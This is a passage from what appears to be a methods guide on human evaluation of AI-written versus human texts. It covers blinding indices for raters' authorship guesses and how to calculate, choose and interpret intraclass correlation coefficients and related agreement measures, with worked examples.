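| Panel 2, human texts | 60 | 20 | 20 | −0.40 |

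Panel 1 can often tell the texts apart. Panel 2 suspects AI everywhere and cannot tell them apart at all. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, propose a measure that makes this plain:

simple index = share of AI texts called AI − share of human texts called AI

If each "don't know" counts as half an answer for each side, panel 1 scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and panel 2 scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. On the first batch of articles in the study by Russell and colleagues, the experienced readers would score 0.89 and the inexperienced ones about 0.05.

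Petroff and colleagues prefer not to offer "don't know" as an answer, because how often people choose it depends heavily on who asks the question and how. In one heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another. The drawback of omitting it is that some people may refuse to guess and leave the question blank.

A more serious problem is that raters guess partly from how much they liked the text. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and guessed the source of each. With the poem and the reader held constant, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point quality scale. Poems that readers believed were human-written scored 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI-written. In other groups, telling readers that a named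 poet rather than an AI had written the poems raised scores by 0.81 points. Readers' beliefs may have raised their scores, liking a poem may have led them to believe it was human-written, or both.

So the index can change even if no rater recognises who wrote a text. The AI poems in that experiment got higher ratings than the human ones, and readers called 61% of them human. The index for the AI poems is therefore −0.22, which may only mean that readers liked them, although it looks like a systematic mistake about authorship. In medicine, Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients to guess their treatment before they feel its effect. Raters can't be asked that early, because by the time they can guess who wrote a text, they have also formed an opinion of it.

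Asking raters to guess the author after every text, as the poetry experiment did, may also make them look for signs of AI in the next one. This could also have happened in a study of Korean essays, where raters recorded their guesses while scoring. It is safer to wait until all the scores are in, then show raters part of each text again and ask for a guess with a reason. A rater who mentions a familiar turn of phrase has probably recognised something. An answer such as "it was too good for a machine" mostly repeats the score.

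### Results from raters who guessed well

If both texts come from language models, it does little harm for raters to know that. Ratings can be biased if raters can tell the two systems apart and have a reason to prefer one, so researchers should ask them after scoring which system they think wrote the text.

If raters often recognise a model's texts and still prefer them to human ones, a bias against AI cannot explain the result, and the model's true margin may be larger. If they prefer the human texts, the bias may have contributed. But not every panel has this bias. Todasco and Cesare found that readers with a more positive attitude to AI were more willing to recommend a story with an AI label, so it is worth asking raters about their attitude to AI at the end.

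A rough calculation can show whether recognition could explain the whole result:

possible bias = share of raters who know × effect of a label

In the experiment by Haverals and Martin, correct labels reduced the share of people who chose GPT-4's passage by 7.5 points. If 40% of the council's raters recognise the source and react as those people did to a label, the model's share will fall by about 3 points. A bias of that size could explain a 53% win for the staff, but not a 70% win. The council's raters may feel more or less strongly about AI than the people in the experiment.

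*A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, on imperfectly blinded trials, sorts participants by both their true group and the group they believed they were in. With texts, sorting raters by belief, for example by dropping those who guessed right, can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 100 people rate an AI text and another 100 rate an equally good human text. In each group, 50 people like the text and give it a 5, and 50 do not and give it a 3, so both texts average 4.0. Nobody can tell who wrote the text, but 40 of the 50 who like it guess "human", as do 20 of the 50 who do not. Dropping the right guesses leaves the AI text with 40 raters who liked it and 20 who did not, for an average of 4.3. The human text is left with 10 who liked it and 30 who did not, for an average of 3.5.

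Sometimes a clue to the source is also a fault in the writing. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, MFA writers tended to reject detectable AI excerpts. They may have disliked the clichés, or they may have recognised AI and judged it more harshly for that reason. Asking them to guess the source cannot separate these explanations, because a writer who rejects an excerpt for its clichés may also guess correctly that AI wrote it.

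Adding two more groups of raters could help, one shown correct labels and the other swapped labels, as Haverals and Martin did. If the labels hardly change the choices of people with the same training, their dislike of the prose itself is the more likely explanation. Swapping labels deceives raters, so the researcher must tell them the truth afterwards, as Todasco and Cesare did.

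## How the intraclass correlation coefficient is calculated

Raters who have no idea where a text came from still give it different scores. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in a table of scores comes from the texts in spite of that. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model of a single score, which for texts and raters amounts to this:

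score = text's level − rater's severity + noise

A text's level is the average score it would get from a very large number of raters. A rater's severity is how far they score below the average rater on every text. Noise is whatever remains, such as the effect of a lapse of attention or a rater's fondness for ghost stories.

The panel gave story A a 4, a 5 and a 3 for coherence and story B a 2, a 3 and a 1. The stories' levels are 4 and 2, the raters' severities are 0, −1 and 1, and there is no noise. Real tables always contain some noise. For example, some raters keep all their scores near the middle of the scale, which counts as noise because a constant difference between raters can't describe it.

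Statisticians measure how much each part varies by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Call the variances T for the texts' levels, S for severity and E for noise (error). If the parts vary independently, the variance of the scores is their sum, and the ICC is the texts' share of it:

ICC = T / (T + S + E)

This is the absolute-agreement version, which counts severity as error. The consistency version leaves severity out:

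ICC = T / (T + E)

For the coherence panel, the estimates are .67 for absolute agreement and 1 for consistency.

The noise in one rater's scores must also be independent of the noise in another's. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, warn that an ICC no longer measures reliability once raters have discussed their scores and settled their differences. Researchers should calculate it from the scores raters gave independently.

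### Four mean squares

Researchers can't observe levels, severities or noise directly, so they estimate the variance of each with analysis of variance. This method uses a table with a row for each of n texts and a column for each of k raters to compute four averages of squared differences, called mean squares. The R in MSR stands for rows, which are the texts, not for raters.

| Mean square | Calculation | What it estimates |
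|---|---|---|
| MSR, between texts | k × Σ(text mean − overall mean)² / (n − 1) | kT + E |
| MSC, between raters | n × Σ(rater mean − overall mean)² / (k − 1) | nS + E |
| MSE, residual error | Σ(score − text mean − rater mean + overall mean)² / ((n − 1)(k − 1)) | E |
| MSW, within texts | Σ(score − text mean)² / (n(k − 1)) | S + E |

Σ means a sum over the texts for MSR, over the raters for MSC and over all the scores for the other two. The last column assumes that the same raters scored every text.

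MSR estimates kT + E. A text's mean is its level plus the average error of k raters. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, so the text means have a variance of T + E/k, which MSR multiplies by k. Rater severity does not affect MSR because the same raters scored every text, shifting every mean by the same amount. MSC works the same way with texts and raters exchanged.

Solving for the three variances gives:

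T = (MSR − MSE) / k

S = (MSC − MSE) / n

E = MSE

### Six stories and four raters

The standard worked example comes from Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, the paper that most later guides to the ICC build on. Four judges rated six unnamed "targets". Suppose that the targets are stories:

| Story | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
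| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Mean | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The raters use the scale very differently. Rater 1's average is more than five points above rater 2's, and rater 2's highest score is below rater 1's lowest. But they largely agree on which stories are better. Story 5 got the highest score, or tied for it, from all four raters.

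The squared distances of the story means from 5.29 add up to 14.05, so MSR = 4 × 14.05 / 5 = 11.24. For the rater means, the sum is 16.24, so MSC = 6 × 16.24 / 3 = 32.49.

Calculating MSE requires a predicted score for every cell. Story 2 is 2.29 points below the overall mean and rater 4 is 1.38 above it, so the model without noise predicts 5.29 − 2.29 + 1.38 = 4.38 for that cell. Rater 4 gave a 2. The difference of −2.38 is the largest in the table and accounts for more than a third of the residual sum of squares, which is 15.29. Dividing that sum by (6 − 1)(4 − 1) = 15 gives MSE = 1.02. For MSW, the squared distances of the scores from their own story's mean add up to 112.75, and dividing this by 6 × 3 = 18 gives 6.26.

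The variances follow:

- texts: T = (11.24 − 1.02) / 4 = 2.56
- severity: S = (32.49 − 1.02) / 6 = 5.24
- noise: E = 1.02

The three variance components add up to 8.82. Differences between stories account for 29% of that total, differences in rater severity for 59% and noise for 12%. The 29% is one form of the ICC, the absolute-agreement coefficient for a single rater's score.

### Six formulas

Researchers usually skip the variances and put the mean squares straight into a formula. For absolute agreement with the same raters throughout, they replace T, S and E in T / (T + S + E) by their estimates and multiply the top and bottom by k. This gives

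(MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n)

Dropping S removes the last term and leaves the consistency formula.

If each text has its own raters, we can't separate a rater's severity from noise. A low score might come from a harsh rater or from an ordinary rater who disliked that story, and there are no other scores by the same person to show which. MSW estimates severity and noise together as a single error, so it replaces MSE in the formula, and the term for raters disappears.

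These are single-rater coefficients. For the panel mean, the error variance shrinks to a k-th of its size, so absolute agreement becomes T / (T + (S + E)/k) and consistency becomes T / (T + E/k). With four raters and the same six stories, the results are:

| Shrout and Fleiss | Raters and definition | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | Different raters for each text, one rater | (MSR − MSW) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSW) | .17 |
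| ICC(2,1) | Same raters, absolute agreement, one rater | (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n) | .29 |
| ICC(3,1) | Same raters, consistency, one rater | (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE) | .71 |
| ICC(1,k) | Different raters for each text, panel mean | (MSR − MSW) / MSR | .44 |
| ICC(2,k) | Same raters, absolute agreement, panel mean | (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (MSC − MSE)/n) | .62 |
| ICC(3,k) | Same raters, consistency, panel mean | (MSR − MSE) / MSR | .91 |

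Six stories are too few to estimate the coefficients precisely. For the same table, the manual for the *icc* command in the statistics program Stata gives 95% confidence intervals of .02 to .76 for ICC(2,1) and .34 to .95 for ICC(3,1).

A coefficient can also be negative, as Jain's was for articles and blogs. The two stories that the fluency panel rated 4, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 4 have equal means, so MSR is 0. MSE is 0.5, and ICC(3,1) is (0 − 0.5) / (0 + 2 × 0.5) = −0.5. A true variance cannot be negative, so Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative value of the classical one-way coefficient as a bad estimate, which is most likely when there are few texts.

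### Reading the labels

In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, the first number identifies the study design and the second gives the number of raters each score is based on. The 3 in ICC(3,1) therefore refers to the design, not to three raters.

*Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) introduced labels that are easier to read. A means absolute agreement, C means consistency, 1 means one rater, and k means the mean of k raters. ICC(2,1) becomes ICC(A,1), ICC(3,1) becomes ICC(C,1), and the panel-mean versions become ICC(A,k) and ICC(C,k). When each text has different raters, the forms are ICC(1) and ICC(k). McGraw and Wong distinguish ten forms, but the six formulas above cover them all because several forms differ only in interpretation.

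Their notation is common in recent work on generated stories. *LLM Review* (2026) uses ICC(A,1) to compare a language model's scores with human ones, treating the average of the human scores as one rater and the model as the other. Its formula is the same one with the terms rearranged. The A stands for absolute agreement, so scoring every story one point higher than people did would lower the model's coefficient, even though the ranking would be identical.

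### Why one table gives both .17 and .91

Most of the range comes from differences in severity between raters, the largest of the three variances in the example. Leaving this variance out raises the single-rater value from .29 to .71. The rest of the range comes from averaging four raters, which raises absolute agreement from .29 to .62 and consistency from .71 to .91.

That leaves the .17. ICC(1,1) counts severity as error, just as ICC(2,1) does, so one might expect .29 again. The two would indeed match on average if researchers used each with the design it was made for. When every story has its own four raters, some stories get a lenient panel and others a harsh one, which drives the story means further apart. With the variances above, MSR would be about 4 × 2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02 = 16.5 instead of 11.24, and ICC(1,1) would be

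(16.5 − 6.26) / (16.5 + 3 × 6.26) = .29

But the same four people scored all six stories, so differences in their severity did not add to the differences between the stories' means. The one-way formula subtracts severity anyway. The .17 therefore comes from using the wrong formula. Shrout and Fleiss warn that this mistake leads researchers to underestimate reliability, and Liljequist and colleagues advise against the one-way formula whenever raters differ noticeably in severity.

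Dividing MSC by MSE is a quick check for differences in rater severity. The ratio would be about 1 if raters were equally severe, but here it is 32. Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating all three single-rater coefficients and comparing them. In their example, which used muscle recordings from ten people on three days, the values were .71, .71 and .72, so the choice of coefficient hardly mattered.

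The right formula depends on the study design, which can't be determined from the table alone. *Intraclass Correlation*, a textbook chapter that reprints the 24 scores, lists four designs that could have produced them. In one, each rater scores a separate set of six stories, so the four scores in each row belong to different stories and their mean is meaningless. No ICC can measure agreement between raters in that design.

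### Choosing a form

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, reduce the choice of coefficient to four questions. Did the same raters score every text? Do they represent a larger population of raters, or are they the only ones of interest? Will the study use one rater's score or the panel mean? And must the raters give the same score, or can their scores differ by a constant?

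For common studies of long texts, the answers lead to these forms:

| Design and use | Form |
|---|---|
| The same three raters score every text, and their means decide which system is better | ICC(C,3) |
| The same three raters score every text, and a text needs a mean of 4 to pass | ICC(A,3) |
| Three raters score a few texts in common, then each scores a separate batch and the researcher combines the batches | ICC(A,1) |
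| Three different crowdworkers score each text | ICC(k), with k = 3 |
| Crowdworkers score different but overlapping sets of texts, and their means decide which system is better | ICC(Q,3), explained below |
| A permanent panel of three experts scores every text | ICC(C,3) or ICC(A,3), depending on use |

When the same three raters score all the texts, their severity affects every system alike, so consistency is enough for comparing systems. Shrout and Fleiss report that the statistician J. J. Bartko thought consistency was never appropriate for raters. They disagree, giving the example of a researcher who has one set of judges do all the ratings and then correlates the judges' mean ratings with another measurement. Severity cannot change that correlation, so a coefficient that counts it as error understates the reliability of the ratings for this purpose.

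Rater severity counts as error when briefings must reach a pass mark. If the town council accepts only briefings with a mean of at least 4, a harsh panel will reject briefings that a lenient one would accept. Severity also matters when each rater scores a separate batch, because one system's texts may go to the harshest rater. The researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the systems within each rater's batch and then pooling the differences, and ICC(C,1) is the right form for that design.

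Absolute agreement is hard to estimate precisely with only three raters, because they reveal little about how widely severity varies among raters in general. Liljequist and colleagues simulated 10,000 tables, each with 20 subjects and three raters. They gave severity the same standard deviation as the subjects' true levels, and noise half that standard deviation. In 95% of the tables, ICC(A,1) fell between .16 and .83, while ICC(C,1) fell between .60 and .90. They recommend reporting both coefficients when raters differ in severity.

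*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small study in which the same three people rated 80 sentences. For coherence, ICC(2,1) was .858. The ordinary correlations between pairs of raters were slightly higher, from .862 to .902, as expected, because a correlation is unaffected by differences in severity between raters. The later analyses used the raters' consensus scores. If these were averages, ICC(2,k) would have been the more relevant coefficient, and it would have been higher.

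A single rater can be much less reliable than the mean of a panel. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The researcher correctly reported a reliability of .90 for the mean of all 30 observers, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below .30. Shrout and Fleiss recommend giving both figures when a study uses the panel mean but makes claims about individual raters.

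**Different crowdworkers for each text.** ICC(1) and ICC(k) are correct only if no rater scores two texts. On a crowdwork platform, one person may score ten texts, and the other raters may differ from text to text. Neither the one-way nor the two-way formulas fit this arrangement. The two-way versions of Stata's *icc* command set k to the number of different raters in the data and drop any text with fewer than k scores. If 30 crowdworkers each scored a handful of texts, the command would drop every text.

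Ten Hove and colleagues fill this gap with ICC(Q,k), a consistency coefficient for overlapping raters. Its error contains only part of the severity variance:

ICC(Q,k) = T / (T + qS + E/k)

If every text has k raters, then

q = 1/k − (average number of raters that two texts share) / k²

When all texts have the same raters, q is 0 and the result is ICC(C,k). When no two texts share a rater, q is 1/k and severity counts in full, as in ICC(A,k). Suppose that the six stories had the same variances as before, but that any two of them shared only two of their four raters. Then q = 1/4 − 2/16 = 1/8, and

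ICC(Q,4) = 2.56 / (2.56 + 5.24/8 + 1.02/4) = .74

This value lies between the .62 for absolute agreement and the .91 for consistency. When not every rater can read every text, a researcher can therefore increase reliability by making the raters' sets of texts overlap as much as possible. Ten Hove and colleagues provide software for the calculation, which also handles studies where some texts have more raters than others.

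Every text in the calculation needs at least two raters. In the fluency study by Xenos and colleagues, only one person read 202 of the texts, so those texts could not be used to measure how far raters differ.

Shrout and Fleiss reserve ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) for a fixed panel of raters "who are the only judges of interest". Koo and Li add that the result applies only to those raters, not to other experts with the same training. A magazine whose three editors judge every submission might be a good example.

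Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed in this sense. A panel recruited for convenience is still a sample, since another team repeating the study would hire other people. Even the judges of the US Supreme Court change over time. If a panel did include every possible rater, it would be unclear what population the coefficient should generalise to.

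Their argument is convincing for ratings of writing, because the claims based on them are nearly always about readers or experts in general. Treating raters as a sample also avoids an assumption that Shrout and Fleiss needed to justify ICC(3,k) for fixed raters, namely that no rater has a special liking for particular texts. This is hard to believe of people reading fiction. When the raters are treated as a sample, such likings count as noise.

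Regarding the raters as fixed or as a sample does not change the ICC(C,k) or ICC(A,k) calculated from a table of ratings. It only changes whether the result applies to those raters alone or also to the population they were drawn from.

Because "ICC" could mean any of these forms, Koo and Li ask authors to report the software, the model of the raters, the number of raters each score is based on, the definition of agreement and a confidence interval. Ten Hove and colleagues also ask for the variances. From variances of 2.56, 5.24 and 1.02, another researcher can calculate whichever coefficient suits a new study, including one with a different number of raters.

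### What more raters would add

A researcher can also make that prediction from a single-rater ICC alone. Call it r, and choose units in which the total variance is 1. The texts then contribute r and the error contributes 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves the texts' share untouched and divides the error by k:

reliability of the mean = r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the Spearman-Brown rule:

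reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The prediction holds if the added raters are similar to the original ones and their errors are independent. It can be made for a different number of raters than the original study used, so a small pilot can help researchers decide how many people to hire. Because the pilot's estimate of r is uncertain, Shrout and Fleiss recommend planning with the lower end of its confidence interval.

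*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) applies the rule to readers who chose between two stories. The study projects a reliability of about .27 for the average of five readers, compared with .60 for the five raters in an earlier study of psychological depth. Working backwards, a value of .27 for five readers means that r is only about .07. Reaching .60 would then take about 20 readers:

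(20 × .07) / (1 + 19 × .07) = .60

The comparison with the earlier study is a loose one, because its raters scored 97 stories one at a time on a five-point scale.

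## What an ICC value does and does not show

A researcher who has chosen the right form of the ICC still has to say whether a value such as .60 is good. Most papers do this with a label from one of two sets. Koo and Li published the stricter set in 2016, but Cicchetti's bands of 1994 are still common:

| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti |
|---|---|---|
| Below .40 | Poor | Poor |
| .40 to .49 | Poor | Fair |
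| .50 to .59 | Moderate | Fair |
| .60 to .74 | Moderate | Good |
| .75 to .90 | Good | Excellent |
| Above .90 | Excellent | Excellent |

Researchers can therefore often give the same ICC a more favorable label by citing a different paper. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) uses Cicchetti's bands for three LLM judges whose average ICCs ranged from .48 to .67, and calls them "fair to good". Under Koo and Li's bands they would be poor to moderate. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) labels a value of .888 excellent, which Koo and Li would call good. Some labels follow neither scale. For example, *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) describes ICCs between .42 and .78 as strong agreement.

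Koo and Li write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They offer their bands as a rule of thumb for studies with at least 30 varied samples and three raters, and they recommend applying them to the 95% confidence interval rather than the estimate. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the three-rater ICC for the quality of the answers was .768, which is in the "good" band. The interval runs from .64 to .85, so "moderate to good" is the fairer label. For the six stories and four raters in the last section, consistency was .71, but the interval runs from .34 to .95 and includes values in all four bands, so no label is justified.

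An ICC is easier to interpret when converted into how often the scores would put two texts in the right order. If the texts' levels and the noise both follow a bell curve, scores with a consistency ICC of .50 order two randomly chosen texts correctly 75% of the time, rising to 83% for an ICC of .75 and 90% for .90. The one mistake in six at .75 may be tolerable when an editor is shortlisting stories, but hardly when a teacher is deciding who passes. Liljequist and colleagues also think that whether a value is good enough should depend on its intended use.

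### One rater's score or the panel mean

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had people rate 60 interpretations of interview excerpts, written by five language models. For coherence, the ICC was .492 for one rater and .744 for the mean of three, and they call .744 acceptable. Koo and Li would call .744 moderate and .492 poor. The team analysed the means, so .744 is the relevant figure for their study, but .492 is the relevant one for anyone planning to repeat it with one rater.

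Even the .744 has limits. With 60 texts and three raters, the usual formula gives an interval of about .61 to .84. Three of the four raters scored each text, in rotation, so their differences in severity did not cancel completely, and the team's ICC(3,k) ignores those differences. Each interpretation was a single sentence, and "coherence" meant that it was clear and well formed, so the result can't show how well people agree about the structure of a 2,000-word report.

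With enough raters, almost any average ICC approaches 1. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, Poženel, Zrnec and colleagues (2022) built an online game in which players rated short hints from 1 to 7. Each of the four levels tested one quality, such as completeness, with six hints that the team had deliberately made better or worse. Among the 265 players with the lowest game scores, ICC(2,1) for completeness was .51 and ICC(3,k) was 1.00. For representation, meaning how clearly and consistently a hint presented its information, the values were .10 and .98.

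The published mean squares show that most of the gap between .51 and 1.00 comes from averaging. Ignoring differences in how severely players rate raises the ICC from .51 to .57, and averaging the ratings of 265 players raises it from .57 to .997, which rounds to 1.00.

Both coefficients are correct. Another 265 players would probably give the six hints nearly the same average scores, but one player's score is a poor guide to that average. Poženel and colleagues sensibly based their conclusions on ICC(2,1), because they wanted to know how well people agree. Even hundreds of raters cannot compensate for having only a few texts. With six hints, the 95% interval for the consistency of one player's completeness scores runs from about .34 to .89.

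An average ICC therefore means little without the number of raters. In *Better Together*, which tested a rubric for written intelligence reports, the average ICC was .498 with two raters, .608 with three and .897 with fifteen. On Koo and Li's scale, the ICC for the same rubric rose from poor to the top of good just because there were more raters. A single-rater ICC of .10 would become an average ICC of .90 with 81 raters.

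Averaging ratings raises the ICC less when the panel is small. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated short Persian literary texts, and the ICCs for their mean ratings were only .395 to .557, which correspond to single-rater values of about .12 to .20. In *An Innovative Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Stage-Specific Knowledge Translation in Biomimicry Design*, 30 people rated the quality of texts, and a single-rater value of .213 became .890 for the mean.

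### Texts of similar quality

Suppose that the noise in raters' scores has a variance of .5, the texts' levels have a variance of 1.0, and all raters are equally severe. The single-rater ICC is

1.0 / (1.0 + .5) = .67

Now the same raters score a set of texts that are closer in quality, with levels that vary by only .2:

.2 / (.2 + .5) = .29

The raters are as precise as before. The standard deviation of their errors, called the standard error of measurement, is √0.5, or about 0.7 points, in both cases. It is worth reporting with the ICC because it does not depend on how much the texts differ.

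Statisticians call this problem range restriction. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) responds to a study that found zero reliability when reviewers judged top-quality grant proposals. Using data from complete ranges of real proposals, it shows that an estimate of zero is plausible for the top fifth even when reliability across all proposals is above zero. It advises against estimating reliability from such a narrow range.

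Comparisons of language models can have the same problem, since several strong models may answer a request about equally well. Range restriction may also explain an odd result from Tourajmehr and colleagues, whose two raters had an ICC of .78 for the fluency of sentences by GPT-3.5 but .42 for sentences by Persian speakers. The human sentences may have been harder to judge, or nearly all of them may have been fluent, which would leave little variation for the raters to agree on.

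A researcher can also raise the ICC by adding bad texts. In the set with an ICC of .29, replacing half of the texts with ones from an old model that are two points worse on average raises the variance of the levels from .2 to 1.2, and the ICC to .71. The raters can see that the old model is worse, but they are no better at telling the good texts apart. If a study compares systems of very different quality, it helps to calculate the ICC within each system as well.

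### Scores at the top of the scale

The texts may differ more than the scale can show. If a good report and a superb one both get the top score of 5, the scores don't reflect the difference between them. This ceiling effect can produce a very low ICC even when raters nearly always agree.

Suppose two raters score 20 texts from 1 to 5. Each gives eighteen 5s and two 4s, but they give the 4s to different texts. Their scores are identical for 16 texts and differ by one point for the other four. The consistency ICC is −.11, because the only texts that received a 4 are ones the raters disagree on. If both had given every text a 5, the ICC would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

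In *Adaptation of the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code to Identify Client Language*, a study of counselling for veterans, raters' scores for the counsellor's acceptance had an ICC of .43 although every pair of scores was within one point. Fewer than 5% of all such overall ratings were 1s or 2s. The researchers suspected that the ICC was too pessimistic and also reported the share of scores within one point. That measure is too optimistic when raters use mostly 4s and 5s, because even scores picked at random will then usually be within one point of each other.

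A researcher who finds a low ICC should therefore look at the distribution of scores before blaming the raters.

### Raters who differ by a constant amount

An absolute-agreement ICC may also be low because some raters score more harshly than others. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters scored simulated consultations about hearing problems. ICC(2,1) was between .53 and .57, while correlations between pairs of raters ranged from .57 to .92. The paper infers that the raters agreed more on how the consultations ranked than on what scores to give them. A consistency ICC would have tested this directly.

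If the coefficients are far apart, showing raters examples of texts that earn a 2 or a 4 may help them use the scale in the same way. If every rater has scored every text, the researcher can also subtract each rater's average from their scores. If both coefficients are low, the raters disagree about which texts are better, and neither remedy helps much. The researcher then needs a clearer criterion or more raters.

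### Thirty Korean essays

A total score can be reliable even when some of its parts are not. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed ratings of 30 Korean argumentative essays. Students wrote six, and four language models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote six each. Each source contributed two essays at each of three school levels (elementary, middle and high), and the models were instructed to write at the given level. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

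The AI essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44, a lead of 18.35. All three readers gave each model a higher average than the students. An AI essay also beat a student essay in 47 of the 48 possible pairs at the same school level. Agreement on the total looks solid, but it is very uneven across the parts:

| Score | ICC(A,1) | ICC(A,3) | 95% interval for ICC(A,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
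| Total | .605 | .821 | .674 to .908 |
| Organization | .621 | .831 | .692 to .913 |
| Expression | .492 | .744 | .534 to .869 |
| Content | .355 | .623 | .320 to .806 |
| Creative content | .185 | .405 | −.072 to .694 |
| Creative wording or style | .158 | .361 | −.158 to .672 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | .091 | .231 | −.194 to .562 |

The readers gave conflicting scores for natural phrasing, which was worth five points. One gave every model a higher average than the students. Another gave the students 4.17 and no model more than 0.83. The third gave the students and GPT-4o full marks and the other models less. The students have the highest panel mean on this criterion, 3.89, but the readers did not all rank them highest.

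Two formal criteria accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the AI essays' lead over the student essays. For spelling and standard usage, an essay got the maximum of 10 points if errors made up less than 1% of its words. All 72 ratings of AI essays reached this maximum, while the students averaged 5.28. For a register suited to the genre, 70 of the 72 AI ratings were at the maximum of 5, and the students averaged 1.39. Without these two criteria, the AI essays would still lead by about ten points, although they scored 3.06 points lower than the student essays on creative content.

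These results depend partly on the rubric, which gives half of all points to expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the official Korean framework that the readers adapted. But the students also came last when Park and Han weighted all criteria equally, and when they weighted all three dimensions equally.

The gap between students and models also helps to explain the high ICC for the total. The published means and standard deviations imply that this gap accounts for about 46% of the variation in the essays' panel means. If the readers' noise was the same for all essays, ICC(A,1) for the 24 AI essays alone would be only about .33 and ICC(A,3) about .60. These figures are rough, because the noise may well have been larger for the student essays. Even so, a researcher who wants to rank the four models should not rely on the .821.

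The study has serious limits. With six student essays, two per school level, and three undergraduate readers from one field, it cannot represent Korean students or readers in general. The models are also old. Above all, the readers had guessed the sources of an earlier set of essays, learned the answers, and then helped write the rubric. In the main round they did not see the labels, but they recorded a guess about each essay's source while scoring it. These guesses may have influenced their scores, and if the readers guessed alike, this would have raised their agreement. Park and Han present the study as a description of these essays under these conditions and do not intend a wider claim.

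### Other measures of agreement

Papers often report Krippendorff's alpha, weighted kappa or a correlation instead of or alongside an ICC. These measures can give very different values for the same scores. Suppose rater 1 gives six texts the scores 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The table compares rater 1 with a second rater who always scores one point lower, and with another who scores one point higher on three texts and one point lower on the other three.

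| Measure | Partner gives 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | Partner gives 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4 | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | Stating disagreement in points |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | .45 | Two sets of scores on different scales |
| ICC(C,1) | 1.00 | .45 | Comparing texts that the same raters scored |
| ICC(A,1) | .69 | .50 | Scores that must mean the same from any rater |
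| Krippendorff's alpha | .61 | .50 | Missing ratings, categories or ordered steps |
| Weighted kappa, squared weights | .65 | .45 | Two raters, with large disagreements much worse than small ones |
| Weighted kappa, linear weights | .25 | .05 | Two raters, with each step of disagreement equally bad |

The mean absolute difference is 1 in both columns, so it can't distinguish severity from noise. It also doesn't reflect how much the texts differ. An average gap of one point is small if texts range from 1 to 10 and large if they all score 3 or 4.

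Pearson's correlation is unaffected by differences in how widely raters spread their scores, as well as by differences in severity. If one rater gives three texts 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is 1 but ICC(C,1) is .80.

Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected if each gave the same mix of scores but assigned them to texts at random. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement with squared weights, and twice as much with linear weights. Squared weights usually give a result close to ICC(A,1). The choice of weights changes the first column from .65 to .25, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the weights.

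Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha calculates the expected disagreement by pairing scores at random from the whole pool, regardless of who gave them. It therefore treats raters as interchangeable, and a constant difference in severity between them lowers it. When disagreement is measured by squared differences, as in the table, alpha is nearly the same as the one-way ICC. For the six stories and four raters in the last section, alpha is .15, compared with .17 for ICC(1,1), .29 for ICC(2,1) and .71 for ICC(3,1). Alpha is therefore a strict measure when the same raters have scored every text and the only question is which texts are better. Its great advantage is that it can use tables with missing scores, and it has versions for ordered and unordered categories.

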